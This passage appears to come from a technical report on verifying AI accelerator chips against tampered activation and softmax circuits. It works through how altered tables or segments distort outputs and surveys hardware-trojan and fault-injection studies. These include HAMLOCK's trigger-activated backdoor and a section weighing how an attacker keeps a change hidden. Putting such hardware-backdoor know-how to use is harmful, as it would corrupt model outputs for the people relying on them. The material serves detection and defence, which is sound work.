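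The harm depends on how the model uses the sigmoid's output. If the threshold for a yes/no decision is 0.5, the model makes the same decisions with the altered PLAN unit as before, apart from ties at inputs of exactly 1 and −1. If the threshold is 0.7, the model accepts inputs from 0.8 to 1, rejects those from 1 to 2.375 and accepts everything above that.

The sigmoid's errors have opposite signs on the two sides of zero, so they cancel on average if the inputs are symmetric. SiLU multiplies the sigmoid by its input, which makes both errors negative. The result for 2 falls from 1.75 to 1.25, and the result for −2 falls from −0.25 to −0.75. With standard normal inputs, the average output drops from about 0.21 to 0.10. The next layer then receives a steady bias that was not present when its weights were trained.

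### A shift count that is wrong by one

In the earlier I-BERT example for an input of −2, the final shift of two places turns 0.5399 into 0.135. A shift of one place would give 0.270, and a shift of three would give 0.0675. A shift count off by one always doubles or halves the result. The absolute error shrinks with the exponential, so doubling adds 0.135 at −2 but only 0.0009 at −7.

If the count is wrong for every input, the whole curve is twice or half as high as it should be. Its shape still looks normal because it has no new jumps and never falls. Inside softmax, the later division by the sum can cancel an error that all the exponentials share.

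The shift count might also be wrong only where it should be two, which is for inputs between about −2.08 and −1.39. The correct outputs there run from 0.125 to 0.25. A shift of one doubles them, so they run from 0.25 to 0.5, and the output drops back from 0.5 to 0.25 at −1.39. The exponential in softmax never receives a positive input, so the checker can't use the normal distribution to estimate how many inputs this affects and has to measure the scores instead.

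The calculated effects compare as follows:

| Change | Inputs affected | Error | Jumps | Does the output ever fall as the input rises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tanh entry near 0 | A range 0.031 wide, 1.2% of standard normal inputs | Whatever the new entry adds | One isolated step up or down | Only if the entry moves by more than about 0.031 |
| One PLAN intercept | Two ranges 1.375 wide, 30% of standard normal inputs | 0.25 throughout | Four, each about 0.25 | Yes, at −1 and 1 |
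| One shift count too low by one | A range 0.693 wide, share depends on the scores | Result doubles | One at each end | Yes, at the upper end |
| All shift counts wrong by one | All inputs | Result doubles or halves | None | No |

### Bounded and unbounded functions

A correct sigmoid output is between 0 and 1, so a wrong value within that range is off by at most 1. The limit for tanh is 2. GELU, SiLU and ReLU have no such limit because they return large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the possible error grows with the input.

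*CAMTA* (2026) describes a configurable unit in which changing one mode setting might produce a large error. In each outer region of the input range, a mode setting can replace the polynomial with a constant, zero or the input itself. GELU needs the input itself in the right-hand region. If that setting were changed to output zero, an input of 50 would give 0 instead of 50, while small inputs would still give correct results. Large inputs occur in practice. *PowLU* (2026) reports that SwiGLU produces outliers during the pre-training of language models, and that some can exceed the range of 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

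Experiments give some support for bounding an activation function's output. Clements and Lao forced digit classifiers to give a chosen wrong label for random trigger images. In the fifth layer, which has 5,880 neurons, they had to alter an average of 1.51% of the neurons (about 89) when the activation function was tanh, and 0.09% (about 5) when it was ReLU. The two networks also had different trained weights, so the bound may not explain the whole gap. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) similarly concludes that functions with a limited output range contain the damage from bit flips in a network's parameters.

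In both cases, the outputs stayed within the function's normal range, but an altered unit's outputs may not. If somebody moves PLAN's breakpoint from 2.375 to 4 without changing any slope or intercept, the second line continues too far, and the "probability" approaches 1.125 as the input nears 4. Unless the circuit clips its results, the only limit is the largest number that the output format can hold.

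### Why the checker has to measure the inputs

Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto (2026) caution in *IGLU* that the normal distribution in GELU's formula may not match the real statistics inside a network, so the formula alone doesn't justify assuming normal inputs.

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) gives measured shares for several small networks that used a piecewise substitute for GELU. The shares may differ somewhat in networks trained with GELU itself. The first row is calculated for comparison.

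| Inputs | Below −1.25 | −1.25 to 1.25 | Above 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 10.6% | 78.9% | 10.6% |
| Vision transformer, small images | 10.3% | 87.4% | 2.32% |
| Character-level language model, Shakespeare | 4.44% | 95.4% | 0.18% |
| Language model, simple stories | 20.2% | 79.4% | 0.35% |
| Language model, encyclopedia text | 11.7% | 88.1% | 0.18% |

In all four networks, inputs above 1.25 are much rarer than the normal distribution predicts, and in two of them they are almost 60 times rarer. The left tail of the distribution varies more between networks. In versions of the same networks with a wider substitute function, 2.82% of the story model's inputs were below −3, compared with 0.10% for the Shakespeare model.

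Even when inputs are normally distributed, how often the unit reads an entry depends heavily on their spread. The tanh entry near 3 is used for 0.014% of inputs if the standard deviation is 1, 0.2% if it is 2, and about one in 2.6 billion if it is 0.5.

#### Rare inputs can matter

Frequency alone can also be a poor guide, because rare inputs can account for much of a function's output. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) studied the SiLU inside SwiGLU in language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. Inputs above 0.88 made up only 2.7% of all inputs in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger one, but they accounted for 34% and 51% of the sum of the squared SiLU outputs, because the function passes large inputs through.

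Ge and colleagues then suppressed SiLU's positive tail in the trained models and measured the loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives the correct next token. In the larger model, capping the tail raised the loss by 0.12 and removing it raised the loss by 0.96, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.6. In the smaller model, the increases were 0.03 and 0.40. Of the published experiments here, this comes closest to testing an altered segment, although its purpose was to study model design and the models were tiny by current standards.

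When Ge and colleagues instead trained models from the start with a function that has no open tail, the loss stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. The damage seems to come from using a function with weights that were trained for another one. A model trained on an altered unit might therefore perform normally on it, so that model's good accuracy would be weak evidence that the unit is correct.

Large models also differ in which tail of the activation function matters. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the inputs and outputs of SiLU at the first token of random sequences, in the layer associated with extreme activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the output vector was 81% as long as the input vector and pointed in nearly the same direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was only 16% as long. These results suggest mostly large positive inputs in the LLaMA model and mostly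 negative ones in the Qwen model. A fault that let negative inputs through would probably distort the Qwen model's activations far more, relative to their correct size.

#### Weighting errors by frequency

Xiang and Wang (2026), in *DAPA*, tested whether it helps to weight errors by how often each input occurs. Their measure is

$$\text{DWMSE} = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b p(x)\,\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

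where $f$ is the exact function, $\hat f$ is the approximation and $p(x)$ is the density of inputs at $x$. They obtained $p$ by running each model on real images or text and recording the inputs. Across three vision transformers and GPT-2, the weighted error had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.97 with the change in the model's performance. For the ordinary unweighted error, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.49.

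A 16-segment GELU circuit fitted with the unweighted error raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.37 to 36.50, while one fitted with the weighted error raised it only to 29.47. One of the eight vision models, DeiT-Base, did slightly better with the unweighted fit.

For the altered PLAN intercept, the integral is about 0.019 with standard normal inputs, while the clean circuit's errors contribute at most 0.0004. But the measure ignores the sign of an error, so it can't show that SiLU's errors all have the same sign. Xiang and Wang also computed it only between −4 and 4, which leaves out the outliers of language models, and they pooled the inputs of all layers. A checker should include the full range and record each layer separately, because a value that is rare overall may be common in one layer.

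A small sample may be enough for the common inputs. With 16 segments, the accuracy of Xiang and Wang's vision model stayed between 81.46% and 81.51% as they changed the number of images used to estimate the distribution. Rare inputs need a larger sample, since an input missing from the sample may still occur in use.

### The attacker's trade-off

An always-on change in a common input range affects many activations, so an ordinary accuracy test is likely to detect it. The altered PLAN intercept is an example if the model's inputs to the unit often fall between 1 and 2.375.

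A change in a rarely used range is less conspicuous, but the attacker can't rely on it to do harm or to stay hidden. A large transformer with 352,256 activations per token would read the tanh entry near 3 about 49 times per token if its inputs were standard normal, but only about once in 7,500 tokens if their standard deviation were half as large. Someone who alters a chip before sale usually doesn't know which models its owner will run, and one model may often use a range that another rarely does. Rarity also doesn't hide the change from a test that covers every input of a scalar function.

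A trigger would weaken this link between effect and exposure, because the unit could give correct results in a common range until the trigger fires. Unbounded functions also weaken it, since a few large inputs can carry much of the signal. For an always-on change, the checker can still rank a model's input ranges by multiplying each range's measured frequency by the squared error that a change there could cause. The ranking is valid only for that model, so the owner has to measure the inputs again after replacing or retraining it.

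## Judging the danger from experiments on activation circuits

To find out how many answers a change would make wrong, somebody has to alter the activations and count the mistakes, because a ranking of input ranges doesn't show this. Several research groups have done so, nearly always with small image classifiers. They changed different functions in different ways, so a checker has to look at what each group altered before comparing their numbers.

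### Forcing a chosen answer for one input

Clements and Lao wanted a network to misclassify one image, the trigger, and to work normally on everything else. They assumed an attacker in the supply chain of a chip that contains a trained network, perhaps with its weights wired in. This attacker knows the architecture and every weight but has no training or test data.

The activation function is only one of the places they suggest for the change. A modified multiplier could produce the same wrong values, so their experiment measures the effect of wrong activations, whichever circuit causes them.

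The experiments used two seven-layer networks. One recognized handwritten digits from MNIST with over 99% accuracy, and the other sorted the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with over 80% accuracy. The experiments tested each network with tanh, which limited the altered activations, and with ReLU, which didn't.

The table shows the average number of neurons they had to alter to get a chosen wrong label for a random trigger image. The counts are calculated from their percentages and layer sizes.

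| Layer | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, ReLU | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 60 | 26 |
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 46 | 16 | 28 | 17 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 89 | 5 | 47 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 3 |

The tanh networks needed more altered neurons in every layer. The gap was largest in the fifth MNIST layer, the earlier example, where they needed about 17 times as many. The median factor over all twelve comparisons was only about three, so the fifth layer alone exaggerates the protection that tanh offers.

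The attack could alter far fewer neurons when the trigger was a real test image and any wrong label counted as success. Altering about two neurons in the fifth layer of the MNIST network with ReLU was then enough on average.

The alterations took effect only for the trigger, so none of the predictions on the test images changed. An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the alterations.

Clements and Lao ran the networks on graphics processors, where altering a neuron means overwriting a number in memory, and did not build a chip. On a real accelerator, the attacker would need a separate circuit for that neuron, or would have to know when a shared nonlinear unit was processing it.

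*FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) objects that an attacker can't realistically get full access to a network's architecture. The objection is fair when a company keeps its model secret and loads it only after buying the chip, but it is too strong for published models, whose weights anyone can download.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations*, presented at a conference the same year, Clements and Lao (2018) targeted the activation function in every layer except the output. Here too, they calculated the disturbance needed for a chosen input rather than replacing the function for all inputs, as a changed table would.

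### One trojan in one processing element

In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) worked with a complete accelerator design. They adapted it to three compact image networks, MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet, and trained these on grayscale pictures of traffic signs. One set had 43 kinds of sign, and a smaller set had ten, all speed limits.

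Most layers have 16 processing elements. Four of them handle the center of the image, where the sign usually is, and the other twelve handle the border. In a 32 × 32 map, the center is the inner 16 × 16 values, or a quarter of the map, so each element processes a sixteenth of the layer's values.

Sun and colleagues put one trojan into a single element and measured how many images the network misclassified while the trojan was on. They averaged each result over three trained networks. The ranges below cover all three architectures and both image sets.

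| Attacked part | Effect of the trojan | Misclassified, center element | Misclassified, border element |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4–9% (whole network) | |
| Convolution | Multiplier works less precisely | 4–14% | Not reported |
| Batch normalization | Multiplier works less precisely | 5–11% | Not reported |
| Fully connected layer | Multiplier works less precisely | 5–9% | No border elements |
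| Max pooling | Returns the smallest value instead of the largest | 16–35% | 8–12% |
| ReLU6 | Output leaves the range 0 to 6 | 73–91% | 68–73% |
| Final choice of class | Probably picks the smallest score | 100% | No border elements |

Sun and colleagues report 68 to 91% for the central ReLU6 elements in their text, but in their tables this range covers both the central and border elements.

A trojan in a central ReLU6 element put wrong values in a sixteenth of one layer. ShuffleNet then misclassified 89% of the speed-limit signs and GhostNet 88%, which is close to the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten equally common classes.

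The ReLU6 trojan did far more damage than the batch normalization trojan in these results, but the comparison is unfair because the attacks differed in severity. The ReLU6 trojan forced values out of their normal range, while the normalization trojan only switched a multiplier to a less precise mode that the clean accelerator already uses for the border of every image. The experiment therefore shows that the networks tolerate a little imprecision in normalization, but not what would happen if the normalization circuit returned ten times the correct value.

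The order of the circuits also matters. A ReLU6 that follows a normalization circuit cuts any oversized result down to 6. If the ReLU6 itself is faulty, the oversized value passes to the next layer, whose weights were never trained for it. The accelerator uses 32-bit numbers, which probably leaves room for values far above 6.

The 100% figure for the final choice of class is almost true by definition, because a circuit that picks the class with the lowest score is right only when the network ranks the correct class last.

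Small differences in the table mean little. One test set had only 180 images, and on the 43 kinds of sign, GhostNet's error rate was lower with a trojan in its convolution layer (4%) than without a trojan (5%).

Sun and colleagues wrote the circuits in a hardware description language but ran most of the experiments in a faster MATLAB emulation. They first checked that the emulation's intermediate values matched those in the circuit simulation. They used the results to decide which elements to duplicate as a defence.

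### Inverted and silenced functions

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) opened the package of a small microcontroller and used a laser to disturb the activation functions of a three-layer network running on the chip. These disturbances are faults, not trojans, because the circuit remains as designed and each shot affects only one calculation. The activation functions were also software, and the laser disturbed them by making the processor skip an instruction.

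A dedicated nonlinear unit has no such instruction to skip, but an altered table or circuit in the unit could return the same wrong values, so the effects are still relevant.

With ReLU, the output became 0 for every input. With sigmoid, the processor skipped the minus sign in the exponent and computed

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{x}} = 1-\sigma(x)$$

For an input of 2, the faulted sigmoid returned 0.119 instead of 0.881. The same kind of fault reversed the sign of tanh. With softmax, Breier and colleagues got either no output or invalid values, and never a usable wrong label. They did not work out why, so this result is not evidence that softmax resists attack.

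They then simulated these errors in larger networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 15 to 80 neurons in the last hidden layer. To change more than half of the answers, they had to invert at least half of that layer's neurons if it used sigmoid or tanh, or silence at least three quarters if it used ReLU.

ReLU was therefore the harder target for Breier and colleagues, whereas Clements and Lao found it easier to attack than tanh. The results are compatible because Breier and colleagues could only set a ReLU's output to 0, which changes nothing if the output was already going to be 0, while Clements and Lao could raise it as far as they liked. Claiming that one activation function is more vulnerable than another means little without specifying which wrong values the attacker can produce.

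Reversing the order of the entries in a sigmoid table would cause the same inversion as the laser, but in every neuron that uses the table, not just half of them. The simulation suggests that a small digit classifier would get most answers wrong if its last hidden layer used that table. A comparison with the reference model would find the change at once, because only the output at zero would still be correct.

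### Trojans on programmable chips

Other groups have tested trojans on programmable chips. Their experiments are better evidence that such a trojan works in real hardware, but most give little information about how a particular activation function responds.

Mukherjee and Chakraborty (2022), in *Novel Hardware Trojan Attack on Activation Parameters of FPGA-based DNN Accelerators*, attacked two accelerators by changing their "activation parameters". This term might mean the constants of the activation function or the values passed between layers, and only changing the constants would amount to changing a table. The researchers report a significant loss of accuracy and say that the trojan doesn't depend on the details of the network, but their abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the activation function.

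Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, in *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, designed eight trojans and tested them on handwritten digits. All eight succeeded in every attempt, and none required access to the model. On average, they increased chip resource use by about 0.2%, delay by 2% and dynamic power by 3%. The network's activation function isn't given in the abstract.

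Some of the eight reduced the network's confidence instead of changing its label. This can be harmful in a system that acts on a probability, such as one that passes uncertain cases to a person. A test that counts only correct labels could miss it.

Vamsi Krishna, Balasubramanian and Yamuna (2023), in *Hardware Trojan Modelling on a FPGA Based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, put a simple trojan into the activation module of one neuron. The network's "efficiency", probably meaning its accuracy, fell by 26%. The module may have contained a sigmoid table, a ReLU or something else, so the drop can't be attributed to a trojan in any particular function.

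The chip in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) ran a network whose neurons exchange pulses instead of numbers. The network recognized the four suits of playing cards with 85% accuracy. The trojan made one neuron in the first layer fire excessively, and from then on the network answered "hearts" every time, which is 25% accuracy if the four suits are equally common.

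The trojan raised the number of logic cells from 44,704 to 44,766 (0.14%). Before it switched on, it raised power consumption from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. A buyer would probably not notice these differences without exact figures for a clean design. The experiment confirms that a single neuron can matter a great deal, but a spiking neuron has no function table or line segments, so the result is only indirectly relevant to a sigmoid or GELU unit.

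#### What an outside designer can learn about a model

Odetola and colleagues tested their own attack on a programmable board with two small image networks. In their scenario, the attacker designs only some of the middle layers, while the customer keeps the first and last. The trojan changes a layer's output values, and it added less than 1% to the hardware overall.

The customer gives the designer some sample inputs and outputs for those layers so the designer can check that the circuit works. Odetola and colleagues found that in one layer, the range of values from 50 images differed by only 2.73% from the range from 100. A designer who builds an accelerator for one particular model can therefore learn the model's activation ranges from a few dozen test samples, unlike someone who alters a general-purpose chip before sale.

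#### No experiment on a sigmoid or tanh table

Three searches found no study that altered a stored sigmoid or tanh table. That is too few searches to conclude that none exists, and Vamsi Krishna and colleagues may have altered one without saying so in their abstract.

*Hierarchical Hardware Trojan for LUT-based AI Devices and its Evaluation* (Nozaki, Takemoto and colleagues, 2021) reports a trojan made by rewriting the contents of lookup tables on a programmable chip. It needed no added circuits and falsified the result for a chosen input. The title is easy to misread because its "LUTs" are apparently the chip's logic cells, not tables of an activation function.

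The result still matters to anyone checking a programmable chip. The trojan changed the contents of existing cells without adding new ones, so counting the cells would not reveal it. The checker would have to compare the configuration file with a trusted copy.

Some recent experiments target parts of the network other than activation circuits. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* presents six trojans that tamper with a small network's weights so that its accuracy declines gradually, while *FINN-Tro* manipulates the final scores. Neither paper shows what a wrong sigmoid table would do.

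The best available evidence on altered functions therefore comes from two studies, neither of which changed a table in hardware. Breier and colleagues simulated the inversion of sigmoid and tanh, and Ge and colleagues cut off part of SiLU in trained language models.

### An attack that leaves the function correct

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses activations as a signal to a trojan on the chip. The attacker slightly changes the weights of at most three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when an image contains a certain small mark. The trojan reads those activations and changes the network's final scores to favor the attacker's chosen class. Without the altered chip, the model classifies even the marked images correctly.

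Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The simplest version succeeded every time. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a version that spreads the signal over several neurons succeeded about 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 2.6 percentage points.

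The added circuits increased the chip's area by at most about 0.1% in a design for an older 45-nanometer manufacturing process. This is an estimate from design software, since nobody manufactured the chip. Amgain and colleagues limited their work to specialized accelerators for devices such as cars and sensors, and excluded commercial GPUs.

The trojan in this attack only reads the activations and does its damage elsewhere, so the activation functions still work correctly. Comparing the nonlinear unit's output with the reference model for every possible input would reveal no error, but passing this test doesn't show that the rest of the chip is safe.

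### What carries over to transformers

None of these experiments used a transformer. Some of their findings should still apply, but the percentages should not.

The most useful finding is that one small circuit can ruin a result if it returns values far outside the normal range. In Sun and colleagues' networks, a sixteenth of one layer was enough. Transformers are probably no safer here. GELU and SiLU, unlike ReLU6, don't cap an oversized value from an earlier circuit. A transformer also adds each half-block's output to a vector that runs through the whole network, which can carry a very large value to later blocks.

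The lack of an upper limit also makes wrong values harder to recognize. Any ReLU6 output above 6 is an error, but a GELU output of 50 is correct if the input was 50, so the checker has to compare the output with the input. Apart from approximation errors, GELU is never below −0.17, never above zero for a negative input and never larger than a positive input. For SiLU, the lower limit is −0.28 and the other two limits are the same.

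The low error rates for batch normalization cannot be applied to layer normalization, because no experiment here altered the mean, variance or reciprocal square root that layer normalization calculates for each vector.

Attacks on individual neurons are harder to transfer to transformer accelerators. These usually load their weights at run time and send many neurons through the same nonlinear unit, so no circuit is reserved for the neuron the attacker wants to target. For accelerators that run several models, Amgain and colleagues assume that the manufacturer also controls the software that assigns neurons to circuits. Under that assumption, the approach might work on language models. One of the HAMLOCK researchers told Help Net Security that he expects it to, but described this as ongoing work.

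An always-on change to a shared table needs no such control. It affects every token in every layer that uses the function. Sun and colleagues' trojan acted in only one layer, so their error rates could be too low for such a change in a transformer. They could also be far too high, because many altered entries would produce errors much smaller than an out-of-range ReLU6 value.

The misclassification rate has no direct equivalent in a language model, which chooses tokens one at a time and bases each choice on the earlier ones. If a faulty unit changed 1% of the tokens independently, a 500-token answer would contain at least one changed token 99% of the time. Many of these changes would be harmless synonyms, but one wrong digit or a missing "not" could make the answer wrong. The owner therefore has to check whether the answers are still correct, as well as count the changed tokens.

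The owner can get better numbers for a particular model without building a trojan, by replacing the activation function in a software copy of the model with an altered version and running the usual quality tests. Sun and colleagues' emulation and Ge and colleagues' work on SiLU show that this is practical. The owner could start with a wrong intercept in a commonly used segment, then try an output that exceeds its proper range in only one of the unit's copies.

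## Examining a softmax unit stage by stage

No test can cover every possible input to a softmax unit, but a checker can examine its stages one at a time. An error in one stage may cancel before it reaches the output, or it may badly distort the weights while they still add up to 1, which is the property people check first.

### From scores to weights

In attention, a row holds the scores of one token's query against all the keys. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Softmax and Layer Normalization with Guaranteed Normalization for Edge Devices*, give the form of softmax that hardware normally computes:

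$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i - x_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{x_j - x_{\max}}}$$

Here $x_{\max}$ is the largest score in the row. Subtracting it divides both the numerator and the sum by $e^{x_{\max}}$, so the weights stay the same. The exponentials then lie between 0 and 1 and can't overflow.

For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the unit does the following:

1. Find the maximum, which is 2.
2. Subtract it from every score, which gives 0, −1, −2 and −3.
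3. Take the exponentials: 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050.
4. Add them up to get 1.553.
5. Divide each exponential by the sum. The weights are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

The accelerator then uses these weights to average the value vectors.

### What a fault in each stage does

The effects below follow from the formula. Nobody measured them on a faulty chip.

A wrong maximum often does no harm. If the unit uses 1 instead of 2, every exponential becomes 2.718 times too large, and the division cancels that factor. This requires an exponential circuit that accepts positive inputs, and many designers build it only for inputs of zero or less. If the circuit returns 1 for anything above zero, the two highest scores tie at 0.400 each. A maximum that is too high reduces precision in fixed-point units. Suppose the unit uses 6 and stores exponentials in steps of 1/256. The four exponentials then round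 to 5, 2, 1 and 0 steps, and the weights become 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. If the maximum is high enough, all four exponentials round to zero and the unit divides by zero.

In the subtraction, an error shared by the whole row cancels in the same way. An error of $\delta$ in a single score multiplies that score's exponential by $e^\delta$, so an error of 2 makes it about 7.4 times too large. A scaling error changes how evenly the weights are spread. If the unit halves all the differences, the weights flatten to 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. A wrong value of 1/ln 2 inside the exponential circuit has the same kind of effect.

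Special values need their own test rows. Software usually hides a position from attention by setting its score to minus infinity, which correctly gives a weight of 0. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a score of plus infinity makes every weight in the row invalid, because infinity minus infinity gives an invalid result that enters the sum.

Now suppose that somebody changes the stored value of exp(0) from 1 to 0.25. The exponentials are then 0.25, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, their sum is 0.803, and the weights are 0.311, 0.458, 0.169 and 0.062. The second score now has the largest weight, and the sum is still 1. In general, if the correct weight of the top score is $p$ and the stored value is $c$, the altered weight is

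$$\frac{cp}{cp + 1 - p}$$

A weight of 0.5 falls to 0.2, but a weight of 0.99 falls only to 0.961. The other weights all grow by the same factor, so their ratios to each other stay correct.

This change is easy to expose because the largest score minus itself is always zero, so every row uses exp(0). Almost any row with known correct weights will reveal it, except rows with only one visible score and rows whose scores are all equal, where each of $n$ scores gets 1/n whatever exp(0) is. Checking only whether the highest score has the highest weight catches the change only when the second-highest score is within 1.39 of the highest. A changed entry for exp(−2), by contrast, affects only rows that contain a score 2 below the maximum.

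If the exponential circuit returns twice the correct value for every input, the numerators and the sum both double, so the weights don't change. This uniform scale error is harmless here unless a doubled number overflows.

Errors in the sum or the division scale the whole row. If the last score is missing from the sum, every weight is 3.3% too high. If the reciprocal of the sum is 10% too high, so is every weight. The order of the weights is still correct, and the attention output vector points in the right direction but is 10% too long.

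Some of these errors occur only in long rows. The top score contributes 1 to the sum and no other score contributes more, so the sum of a row with $n$ scores lies between 1 and $n$. A test with 100 scores per row would therefore miss an error in the reciprocal segment for sums between 500 and 1,000.

| Fault | Weights for 2, 1, 0, −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 1 |
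| Maximum too low by 1, exponential capped at 1 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.147, 0.054 | 1 |
| Differences halved | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 1 |
| exp(0) stored as 0.25 | 0.311, 0.458, 0.169, 0.062 | 1 |
| All exponentials doubled | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 1 |
| Last score missing from the sum | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, 0.033 | 1.033 |
| Reciprocal 10% too high | 0.708, 0.261, 0.096, 0.035 | 1.1 |

A check of the sum during operation would find only the last two faults.

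### Processing a row in blocks

The five stages assume that the unit can hold a complete row, which is impractical when a row has many thousands of scores. Most attention software, and hardware modeled on it, uses online softmax instead. It reads the row in pieces and keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ and a running output $o$. Alexandridis, Titopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *FLASH-D*, describe the step for a new score $s_i$ with value vector $v_i$. First, the unit updates the maximum:

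$$m_i = \max(m_{i-1}, s_i)$$

It then computes a rescaling factor $g_i = e^{m_{i-1}-m_i}$ and the new exponential $u_i = e^{s_i-m_i}$, and uses both to update the sum and the output:

$$\ell_i = g_i\,\ell_{i-1} + u_i$$

$$o_i = g_i\,o_{i-1} + u_i\,v_i$$

At the end of the row, the unit divides $o$ by $\ell$. The factor $g_i$ corrects the earlier results whenever a new maximum appears.

If the same four scores arrive in a different order, with 0 and −1 in the first block and 2 and 1 in the second, the maximum after the first block is 0 and the sum is 1.368. The second block raises the maximum to 2, so the unit multiplies the old sum by $e^{-2}$, which gives 0.185, and adds the new exponentials, 1 and 0.368. The total is 1.553, as before.

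If the unit rescales neither the sum nor the output, the scores of 0 and 2 both get a weight of 0.366, and the weights still add up to 1. If it rescales the output but not the sum, all the weights are too small and add up to 0.568. Neither fault shows when the maximum is in the first block, so the test rows need their maxima in different blocks.

#### Errors that no longer cancel

The online form uses the exponential for both the weights and the rescaling factor, which changes the effect of a uniform scale error. When the maximum stays the same, the factor should be exp(0) = 1. A circuit that doubles every exponential makes it 2, so the earlier blocks count double. With inputs 2 and 1 in the first block and 0 and −1 in the second, the weights become 0.685, 0.252, 0.046 and 0.017.

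The error grows with each additional block. A row of 8,192 scores in blocks of 128 has 64 blocks, so the first block goes through 63 more rescalings than the last. An exponential that is uniformly 1% too high would overweight the first block relative to the last by a factor of $1.01^{63}$, or about 1.9. The same error would have no effect on a unit that processes the whole row at once.

The altered exp(0) also does more damage in this form. If its value is 0.25, the unit shrinks the earlier results to a quarter each time a new block leaves the maximum unchanged. For the two blocks above, the weights become 0.184, 0.271, 0.398 and 0.147. After a few dozen such blocks, the earliest entries in the row have almost no weight.

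These effects occur only if the unit uses the same exponential circuit for rescaling and also multiplies when the maximum hasn't changed. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes attention software for recent Nvidia GPUs that rescales only under certain conditions. As a result, the value it subtracts can be lower than the true maximum for a while, and the exponential can receive positive inputs. Neither a subtracted value that isn't the maximum nor a positive input is therefore a sign of tampering.

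Reordering the keys is a useful way to look for such errors. A correct softmax gives each score the same weight wherever it stands in the row, apart from rounding. With any of the rescaling faults, the weight depends on which block the score is in.

### How some softmax units differ from the standard form

Much of the recent hardware builds on two older designs. Softermax, published by Stevens and colleagues in 2021, replaces $e^x$ with $2^x$, which binary circuits compute more easily. For the four example scores, a correct base-2 softmax gives 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067, unless an earlier step multiplies the scores by 1.443 to make up for the change of base. A checker who didn't know about the base would mistake these flatter weights for a fault. ITA, published by Islamoglu and colleagues in 2023, uses only integers.

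#### NOCTUA

Chen, Shen and Chen (2025), in *NOCTUA*, build on ITA's approach. They point out that a fixed scale can blur the differences between scores that are close together, and so their unit chooses a scaling factor α for each row from a predefined set, according to the row's range. It then replaces the exponential with a bit shift:

$$\text{weight}_i = \Sigma_{\text{inverse}} \gg \big((x_{\max} - x_i) \gg (B - \log_2 B - \log_2 \alpha)\big)$$

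Here ≫ is a right shift, B is the number of bits, and $\Sigma_{\text{inverse}}$ is a scaled integer reciprocal of the sum. With 8 bits and α = 1, the weight halves for every full 32 steps a score is below the maximum. Scores that are 0, 20, 40 and 70 steps below the maximum get weights of about 0.364, 0.364, 0.182 and 0.091. With α = 2, the weight halves for every full 16 steps, giving weights of about 0.552, 0.276, 0.138 and 0.034 for the same scores.

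An altered threshold for choosing α could therefore flatten or sharpen rows while keeping their order and sum. It would affect only rows whose range falls between the old threshold and the new one. Even in a fault-free unit, a third, very low score can widen the range, select another α and change the ratio of two weights, which in ordinary softmax depends only on their own two scores.

The paper doesn't list the values of α or the thresholds, so the checker has to get them from the designers. Chen and colleagues report the approximation errors for their GELU and layer normalization circuits but not for softmax. The complete design lost between 0.6% and 1.1% of accuracy on two language tasks.

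The accelerator has 16 processing elements in a 4 × 4 grid, and only the four in the leftmost column contain nonlinear units. If these four share the work evenly, a trojan in one element's nonlinear unit would reach about a quarter of the softmax rows.

#### FLASH-D

Alexandridis and colleagues removed both the final division and the search for a maximum from the online form. Their unit gives each new value vector a share $w_i$ and the earlier output the rest:

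$$o_i = o_{i-1}(1 - w_i) + v_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \sigma(s_i - s_{i-1} + \ln w_{i-1})$$

The first share is 1, and for the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the next three are 0.269, 0.090 and 0.032. The first value vector has a final weight of 0.731 × 0.910 × 0.968 = 0.644, which matches softmax. The method is exact up to this point. In a 28-nanometer design, the circuit was 22.8% smaller on average than one for the usual online form.

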